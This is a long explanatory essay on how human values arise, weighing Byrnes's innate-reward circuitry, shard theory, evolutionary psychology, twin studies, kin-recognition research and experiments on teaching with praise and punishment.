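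This account implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If Tom works out that Maya is looking at a saxophone, his steering subsystem can't use this information, because it has signals for pain, arousal and goosebumps but none for saxophones.

No direct evidence yet shows that people read each other's feelings this way. Byrnes can only guess which cells and chemicals control attention and the learning rate, and the shifts of attention would be too brief for people to notice reliably. He suggests finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing where its output goes, and studying the targets one at a time.

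*Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) describes one group of neurons that responds quickly to threatening faces and another that responds later to fearful ones. If those responses were innate, the steering subsystem could also detect some feelings in others more directly, without the cortex. Byrnes doubts that innate reactions to facial expressions explain much, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

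### Compassion and spite

Byrnes then proposes a circuit that turns another person's apparent feelings into reward. It depends on two further quantities in the steering subsystem. One is a setting that runs from friend (positive) to enemy (negative). The other is the brief arousal that comes with noticing someone, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws diagrams rather than writing equations, but a simplified version would be:

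reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × how pleased the person seems

Suppose Tom regards both Maya and his neighbour as friends (+0.5), and both seem displeased (−0.8). Maya can affect his career, so his arousal is 0.9 with her and 0.2 with the neighbour. Maya's displeasure gives him a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.36, while the neighbour's gives only −0.08. If Tom saw Maya as an enemy (−0.5), the same displeasure would give him +0.36 and he would enjoy it, so a single circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

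The calculation works for a stern insult, but mockery is harder to explain. If Maya is laughing at Tom, she seems pleased, and a friend's pleasure should be rewarding. The circuit makes mockery unpleasant only if Tom already sees her as an enemy, or if the mockery makes him see her as one. Byrnes leaves most of the rules for how we come to see someone as a friend or an enemy for later work. He suggests that we gradually see people more as friends if they bring about good things for us, and more as enemies if they make our lives worse.

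Nobody has identified the neurons that would hold the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes guesses that they are two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, like the groups for hunger and fullness. Rats free other rats from restraints only when they feel friendly towards them, and this behavior fits the proposed circuit. But Byrnes acknowledges that the rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require them to represent the other rat's feelings.

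### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's output into four streams by whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The person is thinking about something else | The person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
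| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them |

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, so relieving it feels good. Byrnes also expects people to avoid thinking about those who suffer, or to come to see them as enemies, as unimportant or as less than human, because each of these also reduces the unpleasantness. He finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people like to imagine how compassionate they look.

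The desire for approval can develop without a circuit of its own. The social attention reflex fires most often when someone makes eye contact, says hello or talks to you, and the person is usually thinking about you when they do. So most of the reward you get from friends' pleasure comes when they are pleased while thinking about you, and through credit assignment you come to want that. Newborns prefer a direct gaze, which suggests that sensitivity to eye contact starts early, but this isn't evidence for the rest of the argument.

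Byrnes used to think that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we like them. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake in our dealings with them. For example, his nine-year-old craved his parents' laughter and admiration, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. Byrnes also predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, because only strong triggers such as eye contact affect them strongly, but he says he hasn't checked this.

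Approval Reward can work when nobody else is present. Byrnes argues that learned predictors in the brain can trigger real reward and penalty, so a thought can be rewarding in itself. In his account, this is why the penalty for seeing a spider continues after you shut your eyes. If it stopped, you would learn that shutting your eyes solves the problem. When a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans puts on a pair, imagining their reaction gives a weak version of the reward that their actual approval would bring. Byrnes identifies this with pride, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people imagined approval this way 10,000 times a day without noticing.

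The same mechanism would make people follow norms that nobody enforces. Someone who could break a promise in secret still feels some resistance, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which friends found out and disapproved. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't remove the feeling at once, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may be nervous despite knowing it can't escape. The resistance may be small, and Byrnes expects some people to overcome it. He also expects people to take their norms from those whose opinions matter to them, which would explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

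Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain. One reader pointed out that criticising a liar wins approval only if others already see such criticism as a sign of honesty, so approval could sustain the practice but not start it. Byrnes suggested that the practice starts with ordinary conflicts. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry. Everyone learns from such conflicts that people get angry at what they dislike. Anger at a liar then shows others that you value honesty, and those who also value it will approve. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out in detail how the initial conflict shifts the sisters from seeing each other as friends towards seeing each other as enemies.

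Young songbirds provide evidence that a brain can reward itself using something it has learned. As Marblestone describes, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, without being given food for good notes. During practice, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. This makes it more plausible that an imagined audience could produce reward, but nobody has shown that human pride works this way.

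### What the brain atlases show

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko of the Broad Institute offer a different kind of evidence in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort neurons into types by which genes they use. They found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions. Different areas of the cortex contain mostly the same types in slightly different proportions. Many researchers had expected the cortex to be especially diverse, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types.

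Chen and Macosko also describe a power law, in which the number of types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. As an illustration, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 26% more types if the exponent were 0.1, but about 16 times as many if it were 1.2.

They argue this is because a learning system grows by adding copies of the same parts, as an artificial neural network does, whereas every innate rule needs its own hardware. They infer from this that the steering subsystem works as a complex reward function, with separate components for many needs and dangers.

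The weak step in this argument is the one from many cell types to a complex reward function. Chen and Macosko emphasise that these regions do much besides reward. The swallowing circuit, for example, has to adjust to breathing and to what is in the mouth and stomach, and they describe swallowing as one of hundreds of such innate patterns. These patterns would need specialised neurons even if the brain had only ten innate rewards. The number of cell types supports the claim that genes specify a great deal in the steering subsystem, but we can't tell from it how much of that is reward. The uniformity of the cortex also doesn't prove that genes leave its content open, because the same cell types can be connected in different ways.

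Experiments that stimulate specific groups of cells are more informative. In rodents, they have produced thirst, itch, nausea and something like the experience of social isolation. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited. This is good evidence that at least one social drive, the need for company, is innate. Showing that compassion or pride is innate would require much more evidence.

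Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has also made some patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that the steering subsystem can help produce such feelings, although the current may also affect fibres that run to and from other regions. They don't show what normally triggers shame, which is what Byrnes is trying to explain.

The preprint isn't independent support for Byrnes's overall picture, since Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing. But the distribution of cell types shown in the atlases doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.

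### How crude is "crude"?

Pope and Turner call the innate reward circuitry "crude", a word Byrnes says he wouldn't have used. He considers the circuitry "rather complex and intricate in its own way". He guesses that a full description would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. A description of everything one adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

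Even by the closest of these figures, the learned part is hundreds of times larger than the innate part, so Byrnes and shard theory agree that most of the detail in our desires is learned. Byrnes lists a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour called Dani among the things he likes, and thinks it obvious that thousands of such likings don't each have a separate gene. Genes that affect taste help to explain why he likes the chocolate, and a first kiss on the riverbank would have made him like the river a little more. He also suspects that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires", which would make their claim less surprising than it sounds.

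The two sides still disagree about how much a few thousand lines can specify. If the list were short, with items like sugar, warmth and smiles, learning would have to explain nearly all of social life. Byrnes's list includes a circuit that responds to how other people seem to feel, and he thinks there are separate drives for play, loneliness, love, lust and being feared. With these, children with very different upbringings could all come to want friends and respect, though they would differ about whose respect they wanted and how to earn it. His estimate of the steering system's size is a guess, and it can't be checked against the atlases until someone works out which cell types contribute to reward.

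## Evolved adaptations and what genes can specify

Byrnes attributes more rewards to genes than Pope and Turner do, but in both accounts much the same kind of learning turns those rewards into desires. Many evolutionary psychologists think natural selection shaped the learning as well, because food, mates, relatives and rivals each posed a different problem for our ancestors.

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory revives the "blank slate", the idea that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience, and that it conflicts with decades of research on animals and twins. Pope and Turner replied that he had misread them. They were arguing that genes can't attach a motive directly to a concept that each brain learns for itself, which limits how genes can influence values.

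### How a motive can be both learned and evolved

Lungs grow properly only in air with the right mix of gases, but Miller thinks it would be peculiar to say that they learn their structure from the air. Lung development can depend on air because air has always been there. Following Tooby and Cosmides, he thinks brain development works the same way. Genes don't have to specify whatever the world reliably supplies, such as gravity or a mother who feeds her baby. A motive can therefore depend on experience and still be an adaptation, if nearly every child has the relevant experience.

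Learning can also be specialised. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a clicking noise as they drank. Rats that became ill afterwards learned to avoid the flavour, while rats that received electric shocks learned to avoid the light and noise. The rats learned from experience, but they were evidently predisposed to connect illness with taste. Animals can also learn to avoid a food when the illness comes hours after the meal. An eligibility trace of about a second could not cover that gap, so one general rule for assigning credit is unlikely to explain all learning from reward and punishment.

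Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, use "blank slate" for any view that treats such specialised machinery as exceptional or peripheral. They accept that the brain also has some general-purpose procedures, but argue that an animal born with useful expectations, such as that there are two sexes or that open sores are best avoided, will do better than one that has to consider every possibility. They also complain that researchers treat general learning as the default and demand extra evidence for anything more specific.

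The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, points out that even the strictest empiricist must accept some innate learning mechanisms, because learning can't start from nothing. The dispute is about how many there are and how specialised they are. One of his examples is a desert ant that wanders in search of food and then walks straight home by keeping track of its direction and distance. Carruthers also warns against equating "innate" with "unalterable", since people innately dislike bitter tastes but can learn to enjoy them.

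Shard theory is fairly close to a blank slate by Tooby and colleagues' definition. Its few innate rewards are specific, but nearly everything else comes from general learning. Miller notes that even the most radical behaviourists accepted a few innate rewards, such as sugar, so a theory can include them and still be a blank-slate theory. Pope and Turner said the label surprised them. The fairness of the label matters less than whether genes could do much more than shard theory allows.

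### Why genes can't find the concept of death

One way genes might make people afraid of death is by building a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about it. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that this is very unlikely. The argument has three premises:

1. An adult's concept of death is part of the learned world model, which is probably in the cortex.
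2. The cortex starts out locally random, so the neurons that will represent death are not predictable in advance.
3. To build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death, genes would have to connect it to those neurons.

The same reasoning applies to thinking about one's family, cheating on a partner, or noticing that someone has higher status. It doesn't apply to the senses, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places. Turner therefore doesn't object to the idea of an innate detector for cute faces. A comparison with AI prompted the argument. A programmer who wants an AI to value trees can't write code, before training, that will find the concept of a tree in the trained network.

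Turner then infers that the innate machinery is relatively simple. This step is weaker than the others, because genes could be limited in this way and still build many intricate circuits, as Byrnes's position shows.

Turner also poses a trilemma. Either the genome found a way to locate learned concepts that AI researchers could copy, or it found a way that they can't copy, or genes can't directly address most of the mental events that interest us. Turner favours the last option, but the trilemma gives no reason to prefer it. To justify that choice, Turner has to show that the ways around the problem are implausible.

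This problem could be avoided if concepts formed in predictable places. Brains might learn to detect edges in one place, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond that, so a circuit could check the place where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would check the wrong place in their brains. If the circuit were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind should care less about others, and Turner assumes they don't.

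This is a good objection to a circuit that relies on the layout of the visual areas, but a weaker one to other circuits. Turner infers that a blind person's concept of a person has moved, but cites no evidence about that concept. Genes could also build several routes to the same motive, through voices and touch as well as sight, and blindness would remove only one of them. Turner concedes that evolution might have found some other workaround. Turner first put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about chicks.

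In that dispute, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz held that newly hatched chicks peck by instinct. Daniel Lehrman replied in the 1950s that pecking develops from movements the chick makes inside the egg, so calling it innate explains nothing. Lehrman's point is a fair warning against ending the investigation too early. But it gives little support to Turner's estimate, because nearly every chick develops inside an egg. Pecking would then be the kind of adaptation Miller describes, one that develops reliably because the environment is reliable.

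### Two replies to Turner

Miller first replied that genes never need to locate anything in the adult brain. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies or brains, and the variants that work better spread. He argued that if genes had to locate an adaptation before they could build it, spines, hearts and retinas could not exist. He added that the path from genes to even a finger is too complicated for anyone to follow, so our failure to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death doesn't prove that they can't.

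Turner's argument is about how one brain develops. Pope and Turner agree that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, and ask what the selected genes then do in a growing child. Hearts are a poor comparison because a heart takes much the same form in everyone, whereas a child may not have a concept of death until somebody explains it. Miller is right that an unknown mechanism might exist, but he didn't propose one for the abstract concept of death.

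Miller and Turner were partly talking about different things. Miller counts anything that evolved to keep an animal alive as a way of encoding fear of death, including a jumping spider's backward-facing eyes. Turner means a reaction to the thought of death. Adaptations of Miller's kind could be very common even if Turner's limit is real. Turner illustrated this with imaginary frogs that learn to recognise a deadly current but can't evolve a fear of it, because it has no visible sign. A biologist studying the frogs would see all the dangers they had adapted to and might never notice that they had no evolved fear of the current.

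In the other reply, a reader of Turner's essay pointed out that circuits for controlling the body evolved long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, such as a racing heart, so its concepts become tied to the older circuits as they form. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner expected some of this to happen but asked for evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts, and the reader gave none beyond that example.

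Byrnes's learned predictors are a more detailed version of the same idea. If either is right, Turner's premises can be true while genes still influence how people feel about things they have to learn about. Death may be a bad example. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate fear of it.

### What twin studies can settle

Much of Miller's evidence came from twins. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably explain part of the variation. The simplest estimate is:

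heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

Suppose researchers measure how much people value tradition, and find a correlation of 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.4, which means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that population. The upbringing that twins share accounts for another 10%, which is the part of the identical twins' correlation that genes don't explain. The remaining 50% comes from everything else, including measurement error.

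The largest analysis Miller cited, published in 2015, combined 2,748 papers on more than 14 million twin pairs. Average heritability was 0.49 across 17,804 traits, and shared upbringing usually had a negligible effect. These traits include metabolism and heart function, so the average is a poor guide to the heritability of values. For political values, Miller cited a 2021 review that put heritability at about 40%. A meta-analysis of 134 studies found a similar figure for the main personality traits. He also listed studies that found some heritability for religiosity, vegetarianism and attitudes to dishonesty, but agreed that there were not yet very good studies linking political, religious or moral values to specific genetic variants.

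These figures are hard to reconcile with a theory in which genes make no difference to values. They don't show how much of any one person's values comes from genes, because heritability is a ratio:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

If genetic variance is 4 and environmental variance is 6, heritability is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If homes and schools then become more alike and environmental variance falls to 2, heritability rises to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, though nobody's genes have changed. A trait can also depend heavily on genes and have a heritability near zero. For example, nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who have fewer lost them through accident or illness, so little of the variation is genetic. Most twin studies compare people within one culture, so their heritability estimates don't show the effect of growing up in a different culture.

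A trait's heritability also doesn't show how genes affect it. Genes could affect how much someone values teamwork by building a specialised motive for cooperation, or by making other people's approval more rewarding. They could also act indirectly, by making someone tall and therefore more likely to spend their teens playing in a basketball team. All three would make identical twins more alike. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors are very unlikely to have been selected for skill at algebra. Genes might affect it through general settings, such as how fast certain areas of the cortex learn.

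Pope and Turner therefore replied that shard theory limits the mechanisms by which genes influence values but predicts no particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. One of them guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. This reply answers Miller's objection, but it also means that twin studies can provide little evidence for shard theory.

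Miller thought age might provide a sharper test. He argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall as people grow up. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, according to a 2014 review he cited. Another study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of 2 and 7. However, a meta-analysis he cited found small decreases for personality, so it isn't clear that values follow the same pattern as intelligence.

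Even a clear rise would be compatible with learning from reward. Byrnes imagines Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She never meets such ideas in her sheltered childhood, but when she comes across them as an adult, they resonate and she adopts them. People with similar innate rewards may take years to find the ways of living that suit them, and their values would grow more alike as they did. Pope and Turner, like Byrnes, allow that reward circuits may also change with age.

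### Brothers and sisters

Kin recognition is a better test because researchers have proposed specific cues and measured their effects. Helping close relatives spreads copies of one's genes, while having children with them raises the risk of genetic disorders. Natural selection should therefore favour people who can recognise their siblings. They can't observe genetic relatedness directly, so they need cues.

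In 1891, Edward Westermarck proposed that people who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. Later evidence came from unrelated children raised together, who rarely married each other in Israeli kibbutzim. In Taiwan, some families adopted infant girls as future wives for their sons, and these marriages produced fewer children and more often ended in divorce than other marriages. Critics have challenged some of this evidence, and the aversion doesn't always develop. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* (2024) reports that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do.

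In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that people use two cues to detect siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen their mother caring for an older sibling as a newborn, and has to rely on how long the two have lived together. They proposed that the brain combines these cues into one estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, which then influences both willingness to help and sexual aversion.

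More than 600 people, mostly young adults, took part. They reported the favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they were to donate a kidney. Some rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, and others ranked the wrongness of 19 acts, including incest between other people. The table shows how each measure correlated with the years the participant had lived with the sibling, with the number of sibling pairs in brackets.

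| Measure | Mother's-care cue absent | Mother's-care cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 (185) | 0.05 (102) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47) | −0.01 (27) |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 (114) | −0.10 (129) |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 (156) | −0.18 (90) |

When the stronger cue was present, altruism was high however long the two people had lived together. Without it, altruism reached the same level only after they had lived together for roughly 14 to 18 years.

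The researchers counted the cue as present if participants had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and were certain they had the same mother. They didn't ask whether participants remembered seeing their mother with the baby. The measure therefore includes a belief about relatedness, although the combination predicted altruism better than either part alone. The two groups also differ in birth order, since everyone with the cue is an older sibling and at least 88% of those without it are younger ones. The group without the cue also includes step-siblings who may have lived together only briefly, and the wider range of years together could itself strengthen the correlation.

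Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cues override people's beliefs when the two conflict. Among people with older step- or adoptive siblings, years together still predicted altruism (a correlation of 0.38) and men's disgust (0.47). But these results come from only 22 and 16 pairs, and the p-values of 0.04 and 0.03 are one-tailed; the two-tailed values would be 0.08 and 0.06. In the larger sample of younger siblings, beliefs made no detectable difference to sexual aversion once the researchers controlled for years together. But beliefs predicted altruism better than years together did (correlations of 0.29 and 0.12, each controlling for the other). The evidence that cues override beliefs is therefore much better for sexual aversion than for altruism.

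### Replications

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, tested the altruism result in six samples, two from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village of about 600 people in Dominica. Among participants who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, the correlation between years together and altruism was 0.19 in Argentina and ranged from 0.35 (Dominica) to 0.63 (Hawaii) in the other samples. Among those who had, no correlation differed significantly from zero. The difference between the two groups was significant everywhere except Argentina, where the researchers asked only one question about helping and most people gave nearly the highest answer. The pattern held after controlling for age gap and degree of relatedness in the four samples where they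 tested this. Seeing a father care for the baby made no detectable difference, but few participants had seen one parent do so without the other.

This is good support, but the six samples are not fully independent of the earlier work. Lieberman is one of the researchers, and the first Californian sample may be largely the same as the 2007 altruism sample. The two have the same age range, mean age and spread of ages, and almost the same number of sibling pairs (294 against 287). Degree of relatedness also predicted altruism separately, which again suggests that people's beliefs affect how much they help.

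Results for incest aversion are more mixed. A Belgian experiment recorded women's facial muscle activity as they imagined sexual acts with their brothers, and found a stronger disgust response in those who had lived longer with an older brother. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016) found that years with a sister, but not years with a brother, predicted women's disgust at incest. This reverses the 2007 result, in which only years with an opposite-sex sibling predicted moral opposition. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found evidence that early childhood matters most, whereas Lieberman and colleagues generally found that total years together was a better predictor than the age at which siblings began living together.

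### What a simple cue can do

Ordinary reward learning could explain some of the altruism results without any kin detector. Siblings who live together for longer share more meals and games, so reward has more chances to strengthen thoughts of helping. Reward learning is a less plausible explanation for incest aversion, since a history of pleasant company hardly seems a reason for disgust. Parents can teach a taboo, but they would presumably teach it to siblings whether they had lived together for five years or fifteen. A taboo taught by parents also seems unlikely to explain the Taiwanese cases, because those families wanted the couples to marry.

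Lieberman and colleagues also argue that the brain can't learn from scratch which cues indicate relatedness, because it would already have to know who was related to check them. Other people could tell a child who their relatives are, but Sznycer and colleagues consider this unreliable. "Aunt", for instance, can mean a parent's sister or an uncle's wife. If the two cues work as the researchers think, genes must specify something about them.

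Yet the results also fit Turner's premises. Thinking about one's family is on Turner's list of things that genes can't detect. A circuit with direct access to the concept of a sibling would not mistake kibbutz playmates for siblings, but a system that relies on cues would. Innate circuits might well detect nursing, a baby's cry, or the presence of a familiar person. Keeping a separate estimate of relatedness for each person is harder. If Anna has a brother and a stepbrother, her brain has to attach a different estimate to each, and genes can't determine which neurons will represent either boy. The 2007 model includes the estimate but doesn't explain how the brain attaches it to a person. A learned predictor of the kind Byrnes proposes could do this, but nobody has shown that one does.

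Kin recognition therefore counts mainly against the claim that innate rewards are simple, because a short list of simple rewards would not include a rule about mothers, newborns and years spent together. It counts less against the claim that reward builds values. The estimate of relatedness might make it more rewarding to help a brother and more unpleasant to think of him sexually, in which case reward would still build the value. It might also influence choices directly, without reward. Questionnaires about favours and disgust can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

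## Values learned by inference, goals and instruction

Shard theory, Byrnes and the evolutionary psychologists all leave out much of how people come to want things, according to a fourth view. In this view, people treat praise, punishment and other people's example as information about what is right or worth wanting, and their goals partly determine what counts as a reward.

Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If the praise works only as a reward, she should share while he is there to praise her and gradually stop when he isn't. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, think parents usually want more than this. The daughter might conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, though she can't yet see how. In learning theory terms, she has adopted her father's prediction of how much reward sharing will bring. Or she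 might infer that he cares about sharing for its own sake and come to find it rewarding herself. In either case, a lack of praise is no evidence against sharing, so she has no immediate reason to stop.

Inference can also extend a lesson beyond the act that prompted it. In another of their examples, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the counter and a shiny knife. If the scolding works only as a penalty, he learns to avoid the chair. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he may work out that she objects to the whole plan, including playing with the knife.

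Children seem to reason about examples in a similar way. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, infants watched an adult switch on a light with her head. A week later, they were much more likely to copy her if her hands had been free. They apparently assumed that someone who could have used her hands must have had a reason not to.

### Teaching a simulated dog

Ho, Littman and colleagues studied how people use praise and punishment by asking volunteers to train a simulated dog (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 2015). Ho, Cushman and colleagues report the same experiments and several more in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

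The dog moves on a three-by-three grid of tiles. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right corner without entering the garden, which covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route is two steps up, then two steps right. After each step, the teacher moves a slider that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

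If teachers use feedback as reinforcement, they should make sure that going into the house is the dog's most rewarding option. They could reward only the last step, or punish backward steps enough to cancel the praise for forward ones. If they use feedback as communication, they should mark each step as right or wrong, regardless of the total reward.

The total matters a great deal to a learner who simply maximises praise. Suppose a parent praises a child for putting a brick in the toy box (+1) and for closing the lid once all the bricks are in (+2), which ends the game. Taking a brick out gets no reaction. The discount is 0.9, so praise loses a tenth of its worth with each step of delay. Once all the bricks are in, closing the lid is worth 2. Taking one brick out and putting it back, over and over, is worth

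0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 1 + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.7

A child who only maximised praise would therefore never close the lid. The parent could break the loop by penalising each removal of a brick by more than 0.52, or by cutting the praise for each brick put away to less than 0.42. A child who took the praise as a comment on their behaviour would need neither, because they could infer from being praised for putting bricks away that taking them out is probably wrong.

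The dog's task contains a similar loop of six steps: up, up, right, then down through the garden and left to the start. A teacher who marks every step as right or wrong praises four of these steps, including the one out of the garden, and scolds the dog for the other two. The total is +1, so a dog that maximised reward would keep going round. Of the 39 teachers the researchers asked, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all.

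The table shows the average total that teachers gave for this loop.

| What people taught | Teachers | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 different dogs, one step each | 39 | +1.20 |
| One improving dog, after two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
| One improving dog, after seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

With the 24 dogs, 36 of the 39 teachers gave a positive total, and only one gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog. The labels on the slider made little difference. In another experiment, 36 of 40 teachers created a loop when they could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did so when they could use only scolding and praise.

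These results fit the reinforcement hypothesis badly and the communication hypothesis only partly. Of the 39 teachers, 15 marked steps as right or wrong, as the researchers had expected. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and suggest that these teachers may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" first. Teachers also praised the dog less as it improved, as someone using reinforcement might, though a teacher using reinforcement would have had good reason to cut back sooner.

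In the last set of experiments, the learner responded to the feedback. Three groups of 180 people each trained simulated dogs or a simulated four-year-old, who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated feedback as a signal of which actions were correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path. But people were much more successful at getting the second kind to finish the task, because the reward-maximisers tended to collect praise along the path and never reach the goal. The reward-maximisers were able to learn the task, since computer-simulated teachers that used feedback as an incentive trained every type of learner.

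People didn't reduce their praise when a learner exploited it. In the first version, they even gave slightly more to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. But this doesn't show that every teacher was trying to communicate. Ho and colleagues point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create loops that a learner can exploit by mistake. Some volunteers may have tried to reinforce the right behaviour but done it badly, and not understood why the dog was going in circles.

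Research on punishment suggests the same. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment* (2020), found that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it sends a message. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments aimed at the person with punishments aimed at the action. When recipients mistook one for the other, people predicted the recipients' behavior based on which punishment the recipients believed they had received, rather than which they had actually received.

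### What learners do with praise

These experiments measure what teachers do or what people expect of learners, so they don't show that children learn this way. Ho and colleagues argue that children probably do, because the teachers' methods worked well only on learners who read feedback as a signal. The inference is weak because the simulated learners had no interests apart from the feedback. A real child may leave a praise loop out of boredom or to do something else. Nobody had tested whether parents create such loops at home.

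In older studies that tested learners more directly, Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others found that people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed. Someone who hears "well done!" for an easy sum, for example, may conclude that the teacher doesn't expect much of them. The reversal is hard to explain if praise has a fixed rewarding effect, but it makes sense if learners consider why the teacher is praising them.

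Other evidence is less clear. In a 2011 study, some children got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked, while others only tasted it. Three months after the rewards stopped, the rewarded children were still eating more of the vegetable than the others. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the rewarded children had adopted a new preference from other people. But the rewards came with the taste, so the vegetable might equally have become a learned reinforcer.

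### Goals that turn outcomes into rewards

A referee's final whistle delights the team that is a goal ahead and dismays the other. It is the same sound, and its effect depends on what each player is trying to do. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield argue that standard reinforcement learning leaves this out. A programmer gives an artificial learner its rewards from outside, but an animal has to work out for itself how good an outcome is. They suggest that animals keep track of their current state and the state they want to be in, and try to reduce the distance between them. In its simplest form:

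reward = old distance from the goal − new distance from the goal

Suppose a cook wants a soup to have a saltiness of 4, and it is now at 3. A pinch of salt that adds 1 reduces the distance to the goal from 1 to 0, so the reward is +1. A second, identical pinch raises the saltiness to 5 and the distance to 1, so the reward is −1.

This is compatible with innate reward as long as genes set the goals. Sugar is rewarding when we are hungry because the body has a target for its energy supply. Goals that a person has only just heard about are harder to explain this way. McDougle and colleagues (2022) tested such goals in an experiment where people learned by trial and error which options to choose. In one condition, good choices earned points. In the other, each choice led to one of two abstract images that the person had never seen before, and the researchers had said just beforehand which image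 was the goal. The image therefore couldn't have been a learned reinforcer of the usual kind. People still learned from the images, and brain scans showed reward-like responses to them in regions that receive dopamine. Activity in the front of the cortex, which helps people keep instructions in mind, seemed to help shape these responses.

A reinforcement theorist can reply that, since starting school, people have received praise, marks and money for doing what a task requires. The goal image might have its effect because it stands for success, which has been rewarded in the past. That seems plausible, but it changes the theory because the reward system would have to respond to what the world model currently classifies as success. The chime in the chocolate example became rewarding through repeated pairing, whereas the image became rewarding because someone understood an instruction.

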